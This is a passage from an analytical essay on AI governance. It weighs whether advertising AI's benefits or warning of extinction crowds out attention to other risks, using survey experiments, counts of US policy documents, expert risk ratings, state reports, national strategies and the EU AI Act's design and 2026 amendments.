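Participants then rated possible outcomes in up to three ways. *Capability* meant how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it, *likelihood* meant the chance of it happening within ten years, and *impact* meant how significant it would be if it did. The first experiment used capability. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed the other two, so they measured likelihood and impact separately in the second experiment and used all three in the last. The table shows how much the existential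 headlines changed average ratings:

| Rating | February, US | May, US and UK | June, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| Capability for existential harm (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 |
| Capability for immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Capability for immediate harm (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
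| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The starred results remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, a 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives even if none of the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi registered in advance were true.

The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. The only result that supports the critics' view is May's fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051) and did not recur in June. The June estimate implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely in that sample.

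The May and June results differ by more than chance would usually produce, so the studies' designs or samples may explain the gap. Half of the May participants were British, while all the June participants were American. Each person rated only one statement from each category in May but all of the statements in June. Comparing the British and American halves of the May sample would help show whether warnings distracted people in Britain.

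The group that read about AI's benefits is the most relevant to flagship narratives. Hoes and Gilardi chart this group's average ratings for June, but the article's text focuses on the distraction argument and gives no effect sizes for this group. Overall, people thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than of causing immediate harm or bringing benefits, and less likely to do so, but they rated the impact of all three about equally. This does not show whether reading about benefits made anyone less worried. If it lowered ratings of existential harm but not of bias, that would support the claim that showcases crowd out frontier risk. A similar fall in both would look more like the general good feeling that Finucane and colleagues described. Hoes and Gilardi's data are in a public archive, so other researchers could make this comparison without a new experiment.

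Even then, the comparison would be an imperfect test of flagship narratives. Newspaper headlines about what AI can do differ from a health minister's promises, and the study's immediate harms mix misuse risk (misinformation) with application risk (bias and job losses). The control group read nothing, so any difference from it may come partly from reading five items about AI, whatever they said. The better comparison is between readers of good news and readers of warnings.

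The experiments are also a limited test of distraction. Participants were members of the public, whereas Schiff and Schiff studied legislative offices. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions soon after a single exposure, not after years of coverage. Most importantly, the rating scales let people raise their concern about every risk at once. The questionnaires also included a ranking by impact, a petition for responsible AI and, in May, questions about support for AI policies. These come closer to a political choice, but the article concentrates on the ratings.

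### Where attention is scarce

Parliamentary time is limited, so a committee that has ten days for AI and spends eight on frontier models has two left for hiring software, however concerned its members are about both. A review of research on how people perceive AI, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Campaigners can also influence legislators without persuading the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits a three-person team at ControlAI, a campaign group, with using warnings of catastrophe to persuade over a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures.

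Available funding records show no fall in support for work on everyday harms. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, months after the pause letter, raising its annual support from about $333,000 to $550,000. Its grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. On the opening day of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced plans to give more than $200 million to work on AI's present harms. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" also increased after the warnings of spring 2023.

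These figures make a collapse implausible, but they cannot exclude crowding out. Money and interest flowed into all kinds of AI after ChatGPT, and the grants might have grown faster without the warnings. A count of misuse rules before and after a flagship campaign has the same limitation.

Some people argue that worries about AI generally rise together. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that learning about one danger of AI seldom makes the others seem smaller, and that measures against one usually help with the others or do no harm. It quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, who admitted, "I was wrong about the distraction argument". He thinks that neither individuals nor the coalitions that lobby on policy have been distracted, and that campaigners on safety and on ethics have benefited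 from each other since the 2023 executive order, despite their general unwillingness to work together.

The post also says that one concern can damage another without competing with it for time. It argues that the Trump administration's dislike of AI ethics made the word "safety" toxic in Washington, so officials who might have listened to warnings about extinction became hard to reach. A commenter adds that Hoes and Gilardi's finding that warnings about extinction leave concern about bias intact does not show that concern about bias leaves concern about extinction intact.

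People appear to find messages about everyday AI harms more compelling than warnings about frontier risk when they must choose between them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four messages about AI and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The researchers advocate stronger measures against AI risks, including catastrophic ones, and recommend campaigning on jobs and children to create demand for those measures. They also found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news coverage linked chatbots to suicides. If they are right about strategy, concern about everyday harms could bring attention to frontier risk.

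They ran the survey in October 2025, before a surge of warnings in September 2026 changed the debate. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces the surge largely to the researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, saying that his former employers were "gambling with our lives". The AI Now Institute's co-director Amba Kak complained that the warnings had let companies present themselves as the only ones able to solve problems of their own making, but she also saw a "really important policy opportunity and a policy window" in the turmoil. AI Now Institute (2026) lists both remarks among its press appearances. Of 18 items there dated 8 to 21 September, seven have headlines about extinction, doomsday or the apocalypse, and one concerns algorithms that set wages and prices. The warnings seem to have brought the critics more invitations to speak,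 though often about the warnings themselves.

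## What counts of policy documents show

Each of the four accounts implies something about which risks governments write about, which rules they write first and how they respond when something goes wrong.

| Account | Attention to each risk | Rules that come first | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship narratives crowd out frontier and misuse risks | Most for application risk in advertised sectors, least for misuse and frontier risk | Rules for hospitals and schools | A quick response in a showcase sector, a weak one elsewhere |
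| Flagship sectors attract regulation | Most where there are identifiable victims and an existing regulator | Extensions of health, education and licensing law | New rules from whoever already supervises the sector |
| Rivalry, industry pressure and incidents matter more | Most for national security and recent scandals, least for anything that slows developers | Limits on rivals' access to technology, then duties on those who use AI | New rules on whatever caused the harm, in any sector |
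| Frontier warnings crowd out everyday harms | Most for frontier risk, least for bias, jobs and surveillance | Tests and thresholds for large models | Rules aimed at catastrophe, even if the harm was an everyday one |

Counting documents is a reasonable way to test the first column of predictions but a poor way to test the other two. Those need dates and a list of incidents, and the main counts combine several years of documents.

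### How researchers counted the federal documents

The largest count draws on AGORA, an archive of laws, standards and other documents about AI kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Simon Mylius, Peter Slattery and others at MIT worked with CSET staff to sort more than 950 of these documents by the risks they cover, the sectors they target and other features. They used a large language model to do the sorting. The risks come from a list of 24 that Slattery and colleagues had distilled from earlier classifications.

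Hung and colleagues used a later version of the data. Their 684 documents are those that US federal authorities proposed, whether or not they took effect, and whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. For every risk and each of 14 sectors, a document scored 1 if it did not mention the item, 2 if it gave it a few sentences at most, and 3 if it described specific measures in detail, usually over a paragraph or several sentences. Two measures follow:

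breadth = documents that mention the item / 684

depth = documents that treat it in detail / documents that mention it

Health care appears in 170 federal AI documents, or 24.9% of the total, which is its breadth. Of those, 67 treat it in detail, so its depth is 39.4%. Multiplying breadth by depth gives the share of all federal AI documents that treat health care in detail, 9.8%. Education has more breadth (220 documents) but less depth (23.6%), and its share is smaller, at 7.6%.

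| | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents that treat it in detail | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sectors** | | | | |
| National security | 415 | 60.7% | 282 | 68.0% |
| Education | 220 | 32.2% | 52 | 23.6% |
| Health care | 170 | 24.9% | 67 | 39.4% |
| **Risks** | | | | |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 | 38.8% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
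| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5.3% |

The counts of 170 documents on health care and 112 on weapons follow different rules, so they don't show that governments focus more on flagship applications than on risks. A document counts towards a risk only if it addresses the harm itself, but any mention of a sector counts, including a promise to fund AI there. One of the 684 documents is a section of a flood-forecasting law that sets up research fellowships and names AI as a possible research priority. The safe comparisons are between one sector and another, or one risk and another.

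### Misuse, application and frontier risks compared

Counts of federal documents are evidence against the argument that flagship narratives crowd out misuse and frontier risk. If they did, the documents should focus on the ways AI fails patients and pupils. But more documents mention fraud (160), dangerous capabilities (123) or weapons and cyberattacks (112) than mention unfair discrimination (87), worse performance for some groups (84) or overreliance on AI (82), such as a doctor trusting a wrong diagnosis. Weapons and cyberattacks also rank third in depth among the 24 risks.

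Its defenders could fairly reply that unreliable AI, the plainest form of application risk, appears in 261 documents. But the category would include unreliable targeting systems as well as unreliable mammogram programs, and its depth is only 27.2%.

Of the two categories closest to frontier risk, dangerous capabilities, which include skill at designing weapons or deceiving people, receive a fair amount of attention. AI that pursues its own goals, the usual route to loss of control, appears in just 38 documents, and only 10 treat it in detail. Discrimination appears in more than twice as many documents as AI that pursues its own goals, which counts against critics who say that warnings of extinction have captured policy. Those critics can reply that other everyday harms also get little attention. Only 36 documents mention inequality and worse jobs, and 16 mention the devaluation of human work,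 none of them in detail.

Environmental harm is the most neglected risk in the table, with two detailed documents in six years, but nearly every account can explain this. Environmental harm plays no part in the advertised benefits of AI, rules on data centres would slow developers, and talk of catastrophe might draw attention away from present harms. The low count is evidence against only the strongest form of the sector-attraction argument, which holds that promoting AI for the climate is enough to attract rules on the harm AI does to the climate.

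National security supports the rivalry account most strongly, with 282 detailed documents, more than four times as many as health care. The true gap may be larger because AGORA contains no classified documents. But public administration has almost the same depth (68.6%), which rivalry with China does not plausibly explain. The federal government runs both its armed forces and its agencies, and it can give instructions to its own staff far more easily than to a private hospital. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect what the government controls, which none of the four accounts emphasizes.

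The category "competitive dynamics" may support the rivalry account less than its count suggests. It covers the danger that developers or countries in a race will release unsafe systems, and it appears in 251 federal documents, with a depth of 16.3%. It would be surprising if so many documents warned about that danger. The language model may have counted ordinary statements about competing with China, in which case the figure is better evidence of the race narrative than of concern about its effects.

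The contrast between health care and education fits the sector-attraction argument. The federal government has a regulator for medical devices but little direct authority over schools, and its documents mention schools more often but treat them in less detail. Finance helps test the argument because it is heavily regulated but governments seldom promote it as a flagship use of AI. It appears in only 93 documents, but its depth is 38.7%, almost the same as that of health care. This supports the version of the argument in which detailed rules follow existing regulators, whether or not governments promote the sector.

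### Documents and expert ratings

The expert ratings come from a Delphi survey, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing each other's answers and reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes three rounds with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The experts rated how vulnerable each sector was and estimated how bad each risk could become by 2030. For these estimates, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

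Besides the divergence score based on breadth, Hung and colleagues calculated a second that also takes depth into account. For each pairing of a sector and a risk, it replaces the sector's share of the documents with

coverage = √(share × (0.1 + 0.9 × depth)).

Suppose experts give a sector the highest rating for a risk, which becomes 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the sector appears in 25% of the documents on that risk and 40% of those treat it in detail, coverage is √(0.25 × 0.46), or about 0.34, and the divergence is 0.66. If none of them treated it in detail, coverage would fall to about 0.16 and the divergence would rise to 0.84. To get one score per sector, the researchers squared its 24 divergences, averaged them and took the square root, which gives larger divergences more weight.

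On this measure, finance and health care have the widest gaps, meaning too few detailed documents for their vulnerability. Health care is the leading showcase, but its gap is only weak evidence against the sector-attraction argument. The FDA reviews medical AI under general device law, which AGORA usually leaves out, so health care would show a gap in this data even if its regulator were strict.

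Hung and colleagues didn't compare the documents with the experts' estimates of severity, but both studies use the same 24 risks, so the comparison is easy to make. These are the five risks that experts rated most severe, assuming that governments and companies take no new measures:

| Risk | Experts' average chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
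|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 112 | 48 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 21 | 1 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 251 | 41 |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 91 | 25 |

Only one document covers concentration of power in detail. Compared with expert judgement, federal AI documents underweight this risk far more than they underweight weapons. The crowding-out argument gives no particular reason to expect this, since weapons are as far from cancer screening as monopoly is. The industry account does, because rules against concentrated power would fall on the companies that lobby hardest. The distraction argument does too, as its supporters have complained since 2023 that warnings of extinction distract from the concentration of power. Antitrust law, which AGORA would mostly leave out, may fill some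 of the gap.

Environmental harm looks even worse when experts assume that governments and companies take sensible, affordable precautions. They then put its chance of catastrophe at 12%, the same as for weapons and cyberattacks.

The experts' absolute numbers are less reliable than their rankings. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no new measures are taken. People who join a survey about AI risk may be more worried than most, and each of them estimated severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Saeri and colleagues note that subject specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good forecasters do. The order within the table is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) overlaps with the one for concentration of power (12.1%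 to 24.8%).

### What the federal count leaves out

The 684 documents include both proposals and laws. A bill that died in committee counts as much as an executive order that bound every agency, so the count measures what officials and members of Congress wrote about, and only partly what they required. The gap between proposals and laws can be large. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 state bills in 2025 that could affect how private companies use or develop AI, and only 20 passed. Other trackers counted more than 1,000 AI bills that year because they used broader definitions.

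A policy document can describe a measure at length and still make it voluntary. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a different count that scored documents by whether their provisions on each risk were enforceable. Only 2% of the document-risk pairs reached the top score, almost all of them in the EU's AI law and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

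Reliance on a language model is a further weakness. The MIT researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six documents are few for checking 24 risks, some of which might not have come up at all. Hung and colleagues recommend more extensive validation. Their appendix also swaps the descriptions of fraud and weapons, so each appears beside the other's counts. This is probably a printing error, because the main table has the same counts under the same names. If the model had worked from the swapped descriptions, the two sets of counts would need to be swapped.

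The published totals combine the last year of Donald Trump's first term, all of Joe Biden's term and the first year of Trump's second. Separate counts for each term might show a sharp change in January 2025, which would support the explanation based on rivalry and politics. The period covered ends before the June 2026 executive order on frontier models, so the totals can't show whether federal attention to frontier risk has risen since.

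### State committees and the benefits of AI

Reports by state AI committees present the cases for and against AI side by side, which federal documents seldom do. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) searched all 50 states for committees that a governor or legislature had asked to study AI. They found 31, of which 18 had published a report.

The researchers scored how each report discussed the benefits and the risks of AI in nine areas. No mention scored 0, a passing mention 1 and a substantive discussion 2. A report with a whole section on early detection of disease and one remark about patients' privacy would score 2 for the benefits in health and 1 for the risks. With 18 reports, the highest possible total for benefits or risks in any one area is 36.

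Health scored 23 for benefits and 17 for risks, and government services scored 30 and 21. The committees discussed benefits in agriculture but no risks. Benefits also scored higher than risks in education and climate. In education, the committees saw benefits in grading tools and virtual teaching assistants and worried about overreliance, pupils' data and the displacement of teachers. In climate, they described better-run electricity grids and environmental monitoring, and the main risk they raised was AI's energy use. Only three of the 18 reports mentioned environmental harm as a general risk. The overall difference between benefits and risks was statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

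These counts are good evidence for the first premise of the crowding-out argument, that governments advertise AI's best uses. They are weaker evidence that governments neglect the risks, because the committees tended to discuss risks in general rather than by sector. A chapter on biased algorithms might never mention hospitals, and so would not raise the score for risks in health. Part of the difference could therefore come from how the reports were organised.

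To see which general risks the committees raised, the researchers used the same list of 24 and compared the reports with the research literature behind it:

| Risk | State reports (of 18) | Share of state reports | Share of research literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 11 | 61% | 63% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 9 | 50% | 51% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 8 | 44% | 40% |
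| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3 | 17% | 57% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 2 | 11% | 25% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 0 | 0% | 48% |

The committees discussed everyday misuse about as often as researchers do, but mostly left out catastrophic misuse. The literature is a demanding standard because it consists of works written to classify AI's risks, which tend to list everything. Still, of all the counts, this one comes closest to what the crowding-out argument predicts for frontier risk. It does not support the distraction argument, because warnings about runaway AI can't have displaced other concerns in reports that never mention it.

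Another reason for state governments to leave out weapons is that defence is not their job. Ten of the 18 reports gave better government services as a purpose of the committee, so their focus on chatbots for residents and software for drafting documents isn't surprising. Industry may also have influenced what the reports covered. Of the 35 outsiders who contributed to New Jersey's report, 19 came from companies and three from civic groups, though these counts don't show what the contributors changed.

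A state may still act on a risk that its committee did not mention. California's 2023 report and Illinois's 2024 report did not mention AI pursuing its own goals, yet both states later passed laws on frontier models. A researcher relying only on these reports would have wrongly predicted that neither state would regulate frontier risk.

Bills give more evidence of the order in which rules arrive. Virginia Commonwealth University reviewed AI bills introduced in state legislatures between 2019 and 2024. Most of those that passed regulated particular uses of AI, set up commissions or study groups, or updated education and workforce programmes. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes later bills that concentrate on chatbots, health systems and algorithmic pricing. It also reports that scrutiny of frontier models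 intensified after the first laws on them passed. Rules on uses came first, as expected under both the crowding-out and the sector-attraction arguments. But attention to health and to frontier models then grew in the same session, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention to one displaces attention to the other.

### National strategies

Most of this evidence is American. The best recent comparison across countries is by Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. They found that 95 countries had published a national AI strategy by the end of 2025, and they coded 74 strategies, including updated versions, that they could obtain in English. They recorded whether each one contained particular goals, methods and principles:

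| Element | Strategies (of 74) |
|---|---|
| Support for AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

The 59 strategies that aim at leadership are weaker evidence for the rivalry account than they seem, because the category is broad. It includes Kenya's ambition to become Africa's leading AI hub, which has little to do with fear of losing to China. Only a fifth of the strategies make national security a goal, whereas three fifths of the American federal documents mention it. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that countries may put their security plans in separate documents, such as Canada's 2026 defence industrial strategy. National strategies are also partly promotional, so governments are unlikely to use them to publicise their fears. Researchers who look for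 misuse or frontier risk only in these strategies will tend to find little, whatever the government is doing elsewhere.

The ethical commitments are also less substantial than they appear. Although 68 strategies endorse ethical use, fewer than 35 mention human dignity or diversity and inclusion, and fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt the language of ethics without making commitments. Daniel Schiff's findings on American federal policy were similar.

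For the main dispute, the study's greatest weakness is its list of codes, which has entries for sustainability and for safety and security, but none for AI in medicine, deliberate misuse or the most capable models. The study therefore can't show whether countries that advertise cancer screening say less about weapons than countries that don't. Earlier comparisons have a similar problem. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) reviews several that used topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to appear together. One sorted 12 early national strategies and another compared policies from China, the EU and the United States. These comparisons identify the priorities each government stresses, but a government may have dealt with a missing priority in another law.

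The 74 strategies are not independent observations, and a better list of codes would not change that. Faveri and Bhasin found that the strategies have become more alike, especially since 2020, and think later ones probably took their language from those of early adopters such as Canada, China and Finland. Members of the African Union follow its continental strategy closely, perhaps because many have few AI policy staff and use it as a template. If a template covers growth at length but omits engineered pathogens, every country that borrows it will repeat the omission, and a count will record one decision many times.

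## European Union: a law built around uses, with model rules added later

To learn what a government requires, of whom and from what date, one has to read a law rather than count strategies. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is the obvious choice. Its opening pages describe AI's benefits, most of its articles regulate uses of AI, and one chapter regulates the most capable models regardless of use.

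### Risk defined by purpose

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021 and borrowed its method from product safety law. Under that law, the maker of a toy or a lift declares what the product is for and shows that it is safe for that purpose. AI developers must do much the same if their system counts as high-risk. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes two routes to that status. One covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product laws listed in Annex I require an outside assessment before sale. The other covers listed uses in eight sensitive areas, and the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* reproduces the full list.

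Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records, provide for human oversight and test accuracy. In most Annex III areas they assess their own compliance.

A law built around intended uses has trouble covering frontier risk. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and nobody markets a program as intended for designing pathogens. A person who misuses a chatbot at home isn't a "deployer", the Act's word for whoever uses a system, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional activity. Any government that based its AI law on product safety law would have had the same difficulty, whether it promoted cancer screening or any other use of AI.

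### Advertised benefits and regulated uses

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for a law but impose no duties. Recital 4 lists fields in which AI can do good. Healthcare, farming and education already appeared in an earlier draft on the website EU Monitor. Most of the list can be compared with the uses that the Act treats as high-risk:

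| Benefits in recital 4 | High-risk uses in the same field | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Software in medical devices that need outside assessment | August 2028 |
| Healthcare | Emergency triage, eligibility for public healthcare, health insurance pricing | December 2027 |
| Education and training | Admissions, marking, judging what level of education suits a pupil, detecting cheating | December 2027 |
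| Energy and transport | Safety components in electricity, gas and heating supply and in road traffic | December 2027 |
| Public services | Eligibility for benefits, ranking of emergency calls | December 2027 |
| Security and justice | Several uses in policing and the courts | December 2027 |
| Climate, biodiversity and environmental monitoring | None | |
| Media, sport and culture | None specific to these fields | |

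The Act covers health and education well, as the sector-attraction argument predicts. It even covers some tutoring software, because Annex III includes systems that evaluate what pupils have learned, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". A program that marks a pupil's answers and uses the results to choose the next lesson would be high-risk, but one that only explains fractions probably would not.

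Promotion doesn't explain which uses are on the list, though. Climate uses are among the most advertised and have no entry, while hiring and migration have several entries but don't appear in recital 4. The entries mostly concern decisions about a person, who might lose a school place, a job, a loan or an asylum claim. This supports the version of the sector-attraction argument in which rules target uses with identifiable victims.

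Article 59 lets developers in a regulatory sandbox (a trial that an authority supervises) reuse personal data collected for another purpose, if the project serves the public interest in fields such as health, the environment, energy, transport or public administration. The conditions are strict. For example, the data must stay in an isolated environment, and the work may not lead to decisions about the people concerned. This eases access to data for most of the usual flagship applications, but it doesn't exempt them from the high-risk rules, and it doesn't cover education.

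### How models entered the law

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the 2021 proposal sorted AI by the risk of its uses, and the Council (the member states' ministers) and the European Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models. The political scientist Onur Bakiner (2023) analysed 302 papers written in response to the proposal. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, he found conflicting views of what AI is, how far law can or should guide technology, and how much legislators should intervene in scientific debates. Respondents also disagreed with lawmakers about how AI's characteristics should inform regulation. The Future of Life Institute, responding to the draft in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, urged lawmakers to cover general-purpose systems.

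Ministers had also begun work on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT. France, which then chaired the Council, circulated draft articles on it in May 2022. The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release. That position included articles on general-purpose AI, but they applied only to systems that might be put to a high-risk use. ChatGPT may well have been a focusing event, but it expanded a change that was already under way.

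Parliament took the larger step. In April 2023, a dozen members working on the Act answered the open letter calling for a pause in AI training. They rejected its more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention and promised to address it in the Act. Parliament's position that June required developers of "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many tasks, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before release, whatever the model was for. Brando Benifei, one of the two lead negotiators, called it "a concrete response to the risks AI is starting to pose". The position also extended the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. In this case, warnings about powerful models came with stricter rules on everyday harms, contrary to what the distraction argument implies.

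In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the model rules with codes of conduct that would at first carry no sanctions. They wrote in a joint paper, reported by Reuters, that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, developers that hoped to compete with American companies. In December negotiators settled on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with "systemic risk". A few days later President Macron complained that "we will regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent". The case against model rules was about competitiveness rather than hospitals or schools, and this supports the rivalry and industry account.

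Oldenburg and Papyshev describe the Act as aimed at present harms instead of speculative future ones. That description is fair for the proposal but less accurate for the final law.

### The computing threshold and the duties

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if the computation meant to improve it before release exceeds 10^25 operations. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for initial training, 1.5 × 10^24 for generating synthetic training data and 1 × 10^24 for fine-tuning. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold even though the initial training alone does not.

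The developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. Large training runs take months of planning, so the notice can be due before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users, its autonomy or the tools it can use. This partly addresses the complaint that computing thresholds miss small but capable models like o1-mini, if officials notice such models in time.

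Developers of these models must:

- evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its weights against theft and leaks.

The Act's recitals give examples of systemic risk that include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber abilities, models that copy themselves, harmful bias and disinformation. The Act addresses frontier risk only in its chapter on models, which applies regardless of intended use.

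The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A laboratory that keeps its strongest model for its own research may therefore owe few of the Act's duties for general-purpose models, even though a model can also evade control inside a laboratory.

A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, spells out the duties, but developers may comply in other ways. It lists four risks that developers must always consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

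### The flagship sectors

The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, published in April 2025, concentrated on computing power, data, skills and adoption. It built on Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's promise at the Paris summit in February to raise €200 billion. The Apply AI Strategy followed in October, with about €1 billion and a set of "sectoral flagships" covering ten groups of industries and the public sector. Among them are climate and environment, energy, farming, transport, manufacturing, defence, and healthcare, where the plans include screening centres equipped with AI.

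These flagships don't closely match the uses the Act regulates. Healthcare is both promoted and regulated, climate is promoted but hardly regulated, and education has four high-risk uses but is not a sectoral flagship. The strategy came more than a year after the law, so it could have influenced later changes to the rules but not which uses the law originally covered.

National governments had been promoting AI for longer. In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) studied 22 strategies from the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbours). They also observed three committees drafting strategies over six months and conducted three interviews. They found three narratives. The first attaches a society's values to AI, the second ties AI to national identity and everyday life, and the third combines fear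 and hope to create urgency. They call the combined effect "normative entrainment through affect", meaning that a text brings readers' feelings and judgements into line with its goals. The interviews and observations suggest that drafters did this on purpose.

This complicates the idea that governments only spread good news. A strategy that pairs the promise of better healthcare with anxiety about falling behind uses fear to sell adoption. Its readers also get good and bad news together, a situation the psychology experiments did not analyse. Bucher and colleagues did not measure readers' feelings or trace effects on behaviour, and they excluded strategies limited to a single sector, so their study can't show whether countries that emphasise hospitals write different rules from other countries.

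### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025, six weeks after the Apply AI Strategy, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to the Act. The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but disagreement over the product laws in Annex I delayed it. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The amendments, which moved the 2 August deadline, entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

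The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed the timetable as follows:

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | August 2026 | December 2027 |
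| High-risk products in Annex I | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child abuse material | Not in the 2024 law | December 2026 |

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply on the new dates will stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for use by public authorities, whose developers and users have until August 2030 to comply. A company that sells exam-marking software to private schools in November 2027 could keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk requirements.

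Lawmakers also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", so software intended only for convenience or efficiency no longer qualifies. They moved machinery from Section A of Annex I, whose products must meet the Act's requirements directly, to Section B, whose products follow their own sector's law. The Commission must write equivalent safeguards into machinery law by August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, warn that the move leaves workers' protection uncertain. The two trade union officials imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague and keeps no record to explain why. But if the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its safeguards on the same day as the products left in Section A.

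Medical devices, Europe's leading AI showcase, are among those products. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to Section B as well, in a separate revision of device law, but the amended list in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* still has them in Section A. They so far remain under the stricter regime, while factory machines have left it.

The only wholly new prohibition covers systems built to produce sexualised images of real people, as well as general image generators that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. It puts the burden on suppliers, which use-based rules seldom do when the danger comes from misuse by users. The Commission's November proposal did not include this ban. Lawmakers took it up in 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok had created large numbers of such images, which fits the explanation that governments regulate in response to incidents.

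The European Parliament's press release on the June vote, *AI Act* (2026), says the changes help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026) objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act still regulates too much and that Brussels has only gained time.

### Enforcement of the model rules

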